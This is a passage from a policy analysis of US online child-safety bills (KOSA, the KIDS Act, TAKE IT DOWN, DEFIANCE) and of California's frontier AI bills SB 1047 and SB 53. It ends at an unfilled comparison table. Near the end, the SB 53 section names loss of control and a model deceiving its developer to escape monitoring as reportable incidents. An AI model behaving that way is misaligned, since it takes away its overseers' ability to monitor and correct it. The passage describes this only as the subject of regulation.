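House Republicans wrote a new version of the bill without a duty of care. According to The Washington Times, it was at least their third attempt in two years to draft a bill that their own members would accept and that would survive a legal challenge. In March 2026 the Energy and Commerce Committee added it to a package of 12 bills, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), and approved the package 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Republicans of "handing Big Tech a giant gift". The chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, replied that "the absence of a bipartisan consensus cannot be an excuse for inaction", The Washington Times reported.

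Guthrie still needed Democrats, because Republicans could lose only one of their own votes in a party-line vote and more than one of them disliked the bill. In June he reached a deal with Pallone that added provisions on privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). The deal also let states keep or pass stricter laws, which the March version would have restricted. More changes appeared on the Friday before the vote. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) lists several that made the bill stricter, such as removing a requirement that platforms' policies take account of technical feasibility. The same draft dropped a clause saying the bill did not require anyone to weaken encryption.

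The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. Its leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, in this case 256, and allows no floor amendments. No member could therefore propose adding the duty of care, which the full House has never voted on. The vote shows broad support for doing something about children's safety online, but not how many members would accept the Senate's version.

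The Senate bill requires reasonable care in design, while the House bill requires platforms to "establish, implement, maintain, and enforce reasonable policies, practices, and procedures". Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that the House bill's list of harms covers threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial harm from deception. The Senate's list also includes eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. Under the House bill, a platform with a well-enforced policy against drug sales would have met its obligation for that harm. It would have to offer controls that limit features encouraging compulsive use, but would have no general duty to ask whether those features were making its teenage users ill.

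Blackburn and Blumenthal opposed the House bill before it passed. Blumenthal called the revised text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026), and said at a press conference that "we need to stop this bill in the House". On the night of the vote, the two senators called the bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026).

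### The Senate committee and Rand Paul's objection

On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA for the third time, with a substitute text from Blackburn that kept the duty of "reasonable care" (MediaPost, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills*, 2026). Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) describes the vote as unanimous. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists it as a voice vote, so no senator's individual vote was recorded. Some members may have had doubts but seen no point in pressing them, since the bill was certain to pass.

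On 30 September, just before the Senate left for the midterm elections, Blumenthal asked for unanimous consent to pass KOSA. Paul objected. He accepted that the sponsors wanted to protect children, but said their bill would "impose an unprecedented duty of care" and stifle protected speech, according to *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason.

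The Senate could have passed KOSA over Paul's objection, as it did in 2024, if John Thune, now the majority leader, had set aside several days of floor time. The bill had 76 cosponsors by then, 16 more than it needed to end a filibuster, and Thune had cosponsored it himself. But a leader has less reason to give that time to a bill that the House has already rejected in substance, so disagreement between the chambers probably also kept KOSA off the Senate floor.

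### Arguments over the duty of care

Parents whose children died after bullying, sexual extortion or drug sales online have been among KOSA's most persistent advocates. They argue that parental controls leave families to manage risks that companies created and often understood from their own research. A duty of care would make companies responsible for those risks, including risks from features invented after Congress wrote the law. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University who criticised the House bill, said that without such a duty, social media could become "an entire industry that has no duty to design their products with safety".

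Some child advocates, however, backed the House bill rather than hold out for the Senate's. Fifteen children's and medical groups wrote to support the KIDS Act on the day of the House vote, singling out its safety and data protections. They may have judged that a weaker law now would do more good than a stronger one that might never pass. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, was more hopeful about the Senate bill. Its director, Josh Golin, told The Record that campaigners were pleased with KOSA's progress in August.

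Civil liberties groups argue that harm on social media usually comes through speech, so requiring platforms to prevent the harm means requiring them to suppress the speech. For example, a platform that must take care not to contribute to eating disorders may have an algorithm that recommends both posts encouraging starvation and posts by people describing their recovery. Telling them apart is expensive and error-prone, and the cheapest way to reduce the legal risk is to show teenagers neither kind of post.

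The sponsors reply that KOSA regulates design. A platform would not have to stop a minor from deliberately searching for anything, and the viewpoint clause would prevent the FTC from punishing a platform for carrying one side of an argument. These provisions address the fear of a partisan regulator fairly well. They do less about cautious companies, which would make their decisions long before any case reached the FTC. The distinction between design and speech is also clearer for some features than others. A limit on night-time notifications applies whatever they contain, while a change to a recommendation algorithm affects which posts people see. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed as expression, but left open whether that holds for algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

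House Republicans share some of these worries about speech. They also worry that a judge would suspend a strong law before it could protect any children, and courts have already blocked several state laws on minors' use of the internet. Guthrie called the House text "a workable compromise", according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The House text drops the duty of care, but the constitutional objection remains. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, said that the KIDS Act would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet as we know it". EFF also asked the Senate to vote the House bill down, according to McKinney's *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (2026). House Republicans probably cannot know that their text would fare better in court, since the groups most likely to sue or support a lawsuit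 oppose both bills.

NetChoice, which has sued to block many of the state laws, prefers the House bill but has not endorsed it. Its director of government affairs, Zach Lilly, called the amended text "a real effort to improve" on the Senate's "disastrous censorship regime", but said that any law treating legal speech as harmful would have the same constitutional defect. An industry source told Roll Call that companies are used to working under a standard of "reasonable" policies and that a duty of care is less tested. It is less tested for social media feeds, but courts have applied a duty of reasonable care to manufacturers for about a century, so companies are presumably less worried about the concept than about how a judge would apply it to a recommendation algorithm. The industry is also divided, as Microsoft, Snap and X all endorsed KOSA in 2024.

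One opponent of the duty of care argued in The Record that House leaders would not defy public anger at technology companies unless the provision were extreme and probably unconstitutional. The leaders' resistance is weak evidence that the provision is that flawed, because other things could explain it, including heavy lobbying by Meta and other companies.

### Why two majorities have not produced a law

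Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) found members in each chamber describing the duty of care as a red line. KOSA's Senate sponsors would rather have no federal law than the KIDS Act, while House Republican leaders, who want the KIDS Act, would rather have no law than KOSA, judging by 2024. If both are true, no bill will pass, even though large majorities in both chambers want some law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images posted without consent, imposed a duty narrow enough for both chambers to accept the same text.

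Litigation helps explain why the sponsors preferred no law to a weak one. Families, school districts and states had brought thousands of cases against social media companies, and Meta had recently lost trials in New Mexico and California. In August 2026, 52 attorneys general for states, territories and the District of Columbia announced a settlement in which Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion. Meta also agreed to restrict teenagers' access at night, limit daily use and notifications, verify ages and accept an independent auditor, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These terms covered much of what a duty of care might have achieved, at least for one company, so advocates could wait for a better federal bill. They also had reason to fear a bill that might undermine the lawsuits.

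This fear is central to the dispute over preemption. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that the KIDS Act would let companies get cases like those in New Mexico and California thrown out. Pallone denied that it would weaken the states. He called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling" and said its wording left them free to enact stronger laws, "including those with a duty of care". The text after the June deal seems to support him on new state legislation, and Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* described it the same way. Lawsuits are a harder question because many of them rest on older principles of negligence and consumer protection. A company might argue that it had acted reasonably by following the federal standard. Judges would decide whether that argument works, and Pallone's statement of intent would not bind them.

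The White House also complicated the bargaining by trying to combine KOSA with the preemption of state AI laws, an effort Stan (2026) reported that June in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The House left AI preemption out of the KIDS Act, which probably made it easier for Democrats to vote for. Representative Ted Lieu of California called the bill "a good first step", though he said he would have written it differently.

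### Age verification

Neither bill expressly requires platforms to check ages, and the KOSA portion of the KIDS Act includes a disclaimer that it should not be read to require this. Joe Mullin, a policy analyst at EFF, argued in an article republished by Techdirt that the disclaimer means little in practice. A platform owes its duties to users it "knows" are minors, and a court may later find that it should have known. To protect itself, a platform would need to determine users' ages in advance, using identity documents, facial scans or guesses from their activity. Adults would have to go through the same checks, and people with good reason to be anonymous might stay away.

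Supporters answer that platforms already estimate users' ages for advertising and could rely on the data they have. This is plausible for the largest companies, which hold a great deal of data, but less so for a small forum that collects almost none. The knowledge standard matters more here than the disclaimer. In 2023 the Senate bill covered anyone a platform "knows or reasonably should know" was a minor. The sponsors later changed that to actual knowledge or knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances, which reduces the pressure to investigate users' ages but does not remove it.

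Other members want stricter rules on age than either bill contains, which makes a compromise harder to design. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, introduced a House bill banning social media accounts for children under 16. In September, the Energy and Commerce Committee replaced the ban with a requirement that platforms get parental consent before processing the data of users under 16. Houchin then introduced a new ban with a Democratic cosponsor and said she would try to get it into any final package. In the Senate, a bill to require age verification on pornography sites came up at the same August markup as KOSA. The vote was 15 to 13, but the bill did not advance because the committee lacked a quorum, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026). Adding age checks to KOSA might win over some of these members but harden the opposition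 of civil liberties groups.

### COPPA 2.0

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. COPPA 2.0, which Democrat Ed Markey and Republican Bill Cassidy sponsor in the Senate, would extend protection to teenagers under 17, ban advertising targeted at minors and let families have data deleted. It provokes less argument about speech than KOSA because it regulates data collection rather than the content companies show.

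That has not been enough to get COPPA 2.0 enacted. It passed the Senate in the same package as KOSA in July 2024, cleared the House committee on the same day as KOSA that September, and expired along with KOSA. Markey and Cassidy reintroduced it in 2025, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it that June. The House included privacy protections for children and teenagers in its 2026 deal, but it put them in the KIDS Act, which tied them to the dispute over the duty of care. Packaging bills together gave COPPA 2.0 a floor vote in 2024 that it might not have had alone, but it has also exposed the privacy rules to objections unrelated to privacy.

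### After the 2026 election

Before the election, some hoped Congress would settle the matter in the session between November and January. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that the politics might change after the vote, which analysts expected to favour Democrats. Houchin said in October that she knew of no negotiations during the recess, though she thought House and Senate committee staff had probably discussed the issue.

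No vote on KOSA is known to have followed Paul's objection. Senators have instead included a different child safety bill in a proposed amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. It would let victims of online sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Because it deals with conduct that is already criminal, it avoids the question of whether a company should be held responsible for a teenager's depression.

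If KOSA does not pass by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it for a fourth time, in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts those majorities at no fewer than 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Republican House leaders who refused to take up the duty of care will lose control of the schedule to Democrats, whose committee members repeatedly opposed removing it. Democrats will be four votes short of 60 in the Senate, but KOSA has always had bipartisan support there.

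## The TAKE IT DOWN Act

While KOSA stalled, Congress enacted a different online safety bill in just over three months. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 13 February 2025, the House passed the same text on 28 April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including fakes made with AI, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

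The Act only partly fits the definition of a modest bill, because it creates new crimes and requires platforms to remove particular content. PATA would impose lighter duties but has never had a committee vote. Something other than mildness must therefore explain why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed.

### What the law does

The criminal part of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers both real images and "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it and either meant to cause harm or did cause it. Images that are a matter of public concern are exempt, as is anything the person shown voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish an image is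 also a crime. Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to a partner, does not count as consent to its publication.

The person shown in an image can request its removal by sending the platform a signed notice that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty, even against nonprofits, which are usually outside its authority. Congress gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up the process.

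### Two attempts

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, who had earlier sponsored the Honest Ads Act, introduced the bill in 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously that summer, and the full Senate passed it without objection in early December. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended a month later.

Cruz reintroduced the bill in 2025. By then he chaired the Commerce Committee, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Senate again passed it by unanimous consent. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it in April, and House leaders brought it up under the fast-track procedure, according to Legisletter's *S. 146*.

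The closest comparison is the DEFIANCE Act, which would let deepfake victims sue. After it died in the House in 2024, the Senate passed it again by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, but the House has never voted on it. A good explanation of why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed should also explain why the same bill failed in 2024 and why the DEFIANCE Act has failed since.

### Why it passed

The harm is specific, and few people defend those who cause it. The law protects an identifiable person in a particular image, so members did not have to worry about a future official deciding which posts were bad for teenagers, as they did with KOSA. The Romance Scam Prevention Act, which became law in October 2026, also targets a narrow harm. A narrow subject probably helps a bill through the House, but it was not enough for the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024 or for the DEFIANCE Act, which covers much the same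 harm.

The bill also has no clause overriding state law, so it avoided the fight over preemption that later complicated the KIDS Act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) praised it for "respecting existing laws". But the DEFIANCE Act would also leave state laws in place if they protect victims at least as well as it does, so preemption doesn't explain why only the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed.

Large platforms backed the bill early. Meta, Microsoft and TikTok supported it by the summer of 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz’s TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Google had joined them by December. More than 120 organisations, including Amazon, Snap and X, supported the bill when the House passed it, according to the committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*.

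The companies had reasons to like the law. It protects them from liability when they remove an image in good faith, gives victims no new right to sue them, and sets a 48-hour deadline that is easier to meet for a company with thousands of moderators than for a small forum. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, called the industry's support "shortsighted" and warned that the law "spells trouble" for any service hosting other people's content. Industry backing presumably spared the bill the kind of lobbying that Meta directed at KOSA. But it cannot explain why the bill failed in 2024 and passed in 2025, because most of the largest companies already supported it when it died in the House.

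White House support did change between the two attempts. In March 2025 First Lady Melania Trump joined Cruz and the bill's lead House sponsor, the Florida Republican María Elvira Salazar, at a roundtable with victims and urged the House to act. President Trump told Congress that he looked forward to signing the bill. Axios (2025) described the First Lady's backing as crucial and reported that she was not then involved with the DEFIANCE Act. White House support fits both comparisons better than the other usual explanations do.

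Still, the House had only a month to act in 2024 and almost two years in 2025, so the bill might have passed the second time without her. The lopsided vote also suggests that few members needed persuading. If she made the difference, she probably did so by getting House leaders to schedule a vote quickly.

Cruz's position as committee chair seems less important. When the Senate first passed the bill, he was only the committee's senior Republican, according to the Benton Institute's *Senate Unanimously Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI ‘Revenge Porn’*. The chairmanship may have sped up the second Senate vote, but it gave him no formal power in the House, where the bill had died. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who sponsors the DEFIANCE Act, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee when the Senate first passed that bill, and the House still ignored it.

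### False takedowns and encryption

Digital rights groups directed most of their criticism at the removal duty. They feared that people would use it against lawful images, such as news photographs or pornography that the performers had agreed to publish. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), critics object that the person who posted an image has no way to challenge a platform's good-faith decision to remove it. The copyright complaint system does let that person contest a removal.

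The incentives support this fear. A platform that wrongly removes an image in good faith faces little legal risk, while one that wrongly leaves an image up could owe the FTC tens of thousands of dollars. The removal duty also lacks some of the limits that apply to the criminal offense, such as the exemption for matters of public concern.

Supporters answered that the images have almost no value as speech. *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act 4.8.25* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the bill was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That argument is a good defence of the criminal provisions, and the Congressional Research Service found that the highest courts of six states have upheld similar state crimes against free speech challenges. It is a weaker defence of the removal duty, because the concern there is notices targeting images the law was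 never meant to cover. Most of the state laws had no such duty, so those rulings give little guidance on it.

Critics feared that companies would weaken the encryption of private messages to comply with the law. The law exempts email but does not mention messaging apps, and the American Action Forum's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an analysis written before the House vote, interpreted the bill as covering them. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company cannot look for copies of a reported image.

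The law's wording gives an encrypted service some defences. The service could argue that private chats are not a public forum, or that an image sent to one person has not been "published", a term the law leaves undefined. The FTC can act only against a failure to "reasonably comply", and reasonable compliance arguably does not require a company to search messages it cannot read. Congress could have settled the matter by explicitly exempting encrypted messages, but it did not.

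### Enforcement so far

The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. It had reminded 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X, of their obligations. It then sent warnings to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. The FTC said these companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September the FTC was still inviting complaints about platforms that missed the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

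The agency does not appear to have sued anyone under the removal duty yet, and the court in the first lawsuit may have to settle some basic questions. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a platform could claim immunity under Section 230, because the Act does not specify how the two laws interact. A platform could also argue that the removal duty does not apply to AI-generated images, because the criminal part of the Act names "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". This argument looks weaker, since the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

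Prosecutors have made more progress with the criminal part, which took effect as soon as Trump signed the law. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under it, received 15 years in prison in September 2026. Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Those crimes presumably account for most of the sentence, since the Act's maximum is two or three years. The case shows that prosecutors can use the new crime, but they could have brought serious charges against Strahler without it.

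### The DEFIANCE Act and the right to sue

Under the DEFIANCE Act, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexually explicit deepfake without consent, requested and received one, or kept one intending to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to assault, stalking or harassment, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks members' positions. Victims would have ten years to sue.

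A right to sue has stopped other technology bills, including the federal privacy bill whose markup was canceled in 2024, and it briefly stopped this one. When Durbin sought unanimous consent in June 2024, Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. Six weeks later, the Senate passed the bill without objection.

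There are several reasons to doubt that the right to sue has held the bill up since. The bill makes individuals liable, not the platforms where deepfakes circulate, as the Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* noted, so technology companies have less to fear from it than from the privacy bill. Microsoft and OpenAI have endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*. In 2022, Congress also created a federal right to sue over real intimate images as part of a must-pass spending law, and the DEFIANCE Act would extend that right to fakes.

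Free speech groups are also not the reason Congress has yet to enact the DEFIANCE Act. Axios reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, supported that bill but not the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress did enact.

In July 2026, four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny a victory to its lead House sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who has not ruled out running for president in 2028. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) recounted their claim. The four were anonymous, and people working on a stalled bill have an interest in blaming the leadership. But Republican leaders have offered no objection to the text that would explain the delay. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the bill, according to Wheeler's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But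 They Don’t Want To Pass It*. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called it "very important" but had no committee action planned.

The DEFIANCE Act's right to sue may have mattered indirectly, by sending the House version to Jordan's Judiciary Committee, where it has stayed since May 2025. The TAKE IT DOWN Act amended communications law and went through the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Senate-passed version of the DEFIANCE Act is at the House desk, so Johnson could bring it to the floor without waiting for Jordan.

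Ocasio-Cortez gave a different reason for the bill's first failure. In the Washington Examiner's *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC to push House* (2026), she said the Senate had passed it too close to the end of the term. But the House had five months to act in 2024, and it has had almost eleven months this time. Lack of time explains the TAKE IT DOWN Act's failure in 2024 much better than it explains this bill's.

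Advocates had expected the DEFIANCE Act to follow the same path as the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In May 2025 Omny Miranda Martone, whose organisation had helped write the DEFIANCE Act and pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, told Axios that the Senate would probably pass the DEFIANCE Act "very quickly" and the House a few months later. The Senate took eight months. Martone knew both bills well and had just seen one pass, but still misjudged how long the other would take.

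By 2 December 2026 the House had not voted on the bill, although Paris Hilton, a prominent supporter, had visited the Capitol two weeks earlier. If the bill has to start again in January, the Democrats who will then control the House schedule will have no reason to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory. Another stall would suggest that the right to sue is a bigger obstacle than it now appears.

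## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills, and much the same legislature passed them. Of all American AI bills, these two come closest to a controlled comparison, although both the text and the circumstances changed.

### What SB 1047 would have required

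The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. A company that adapted a covered model with further training, known as fine-tuning, would take on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

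Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to secure a covered model against theft and write a safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check that the company had followed it. The public would see a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and keep records that would let others repeat its tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or use one internally for anything beyond training and testing. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026.

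The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. The limit to copies the developer controlled addressed critics' concern that developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, cannot recall the copies. Open developers still faced a risk of liability because their duty of care extended to versions that other people made with a small amount of fine-tuning, so they had to consider what others might do after removing the safeguards.

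Liability depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the same negligence standard that KOSA's sponsors wanted for social media. A court would consider the quality of the protocol, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a newly trained model, the maximum for a first violation would therefore have exceeded $10 million. The attorney general could also seek damages. If a company failed to publish its protocol but nobody was in danger, a court could order it to comply but could not impose the percentage penalty.

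SB 1047 only partly fits the definition of a modest bill. It would not have required developers to get a licence, and most of its duties concerned disclosure, audits and reasonable care, but it would have banned the release of some models.

### The August amendments and the votes

The legislature weakened the bill before it reached Newsom. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated 19 and 22 August 2024. The August changes removed the threat of perjury charges for false safety certifications and dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, leaving a nine-member board inside an existing agency. Developers would have to take reasonable care rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The attorney general would no longer be able to seek civil penalties from a developer for unsafe practices before harm had occurred or become imminent. The changes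 also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which protected smaller companies.

Several of these changes addressed objections from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, and OpenAI argued that rules on such risks should come from Congress. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported the bill.

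Researchers were divided too. Deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill because they thought catastrophic risks were serious enough to justify legal duties. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would harm open models and academic research. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it, a step Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, called unusual.

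The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry on the bill. Overriding Newsom's veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received. The legislature had not overridden a governor in more than four decades, so the veto was effectively final.

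### The veto and the replies to it

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated models by size. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about the actual risks of AI systems.

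Newsom rejected some of the other arguments against the bill. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Regulatory fragmentation was therefore probably not a major reason for the veto, although a law review article lists it among Newsom's concerns.

Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, rather than big technology companies, dominate the field. But few small companies or universities spend $100 million training a model, so the bill would have affected most of them only indirectly, for instance if large developers had stopped releasing open models.

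In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued that its safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes the safety protocol but leaves out the release ban and the liability for harm. Newsom's point about small models was a better argument for adding rules later than for leaving large models without any, since new capabilities usually appear first in the most expensive models.

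### The expert report

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three academic leaders to advise on what California should do instead. They were Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), that June. The report took no position on any particular bill.

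The working group's approach was "trust but verify". It argued that developers know the most about their own models, so the state should rely on their expertise, require them to disclose what they find, and let outsiders check it. To show that disclosure was needed, it cited a 2024 transparency index on which major developers scored an average of 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for the effects of their models once in use. It also pointed to tobacco and oil companies, which had kept research on the harms of their products from the public.

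Bommasani and colleagues made recommendations in several areas:

- **Disclosure:** Developers should reveal more about their safety practices, security and testing before release.
- **Outside evaluation:** Independent researchers should have legal protection when they test models, because companies' terms of use often forbid such work.
- **Whistleblowers:** Lawmakers should consider protecting people who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law, and weigh the benefits of covering contractors against the cost.
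- **Incidents:** Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to. The definition should start narrow and change as officials learn from the reports.
- **Coverage:** Thresholds should be easy to update and should not rely on computing power alone. The group advised against general measures of company size, because a small developer can build a powerful model.

The group also found that evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The group advised keeping required disclosures factual and uncontroversial to meet the easier First Amendment test that the Ninth Circuit had declined to apply to AB 587.

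### From the report to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May. In July, three weeks after the expert report came out, he added the disclosure rules. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented them as based on the report's recommendations. The unanimous vote in May is therefore poor evidence of support for the law California eventually enacted.

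The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control.

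The framework must cover ten subjects, including testing, precautions, the use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased models. The company chooses the content but must follow what it publishes. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security details. Because dangers can arise before release, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

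All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of a model, or tampering with it, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
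- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain colleagues, but it protects only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

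Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. They apply only to large frontier developers, for which $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident does not face this fine.

The legislature weakened SB 53 about a week before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes the changes since its previous vote to "opposition concerns". The amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower rules and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law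 Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, linked the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The removal of the audits shows in the law's opening findings, several of which closely follow the expert report. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key tools for transparency. The matching sentence in the law leaves out third-party evaluations.

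The two final texts compare as follows.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
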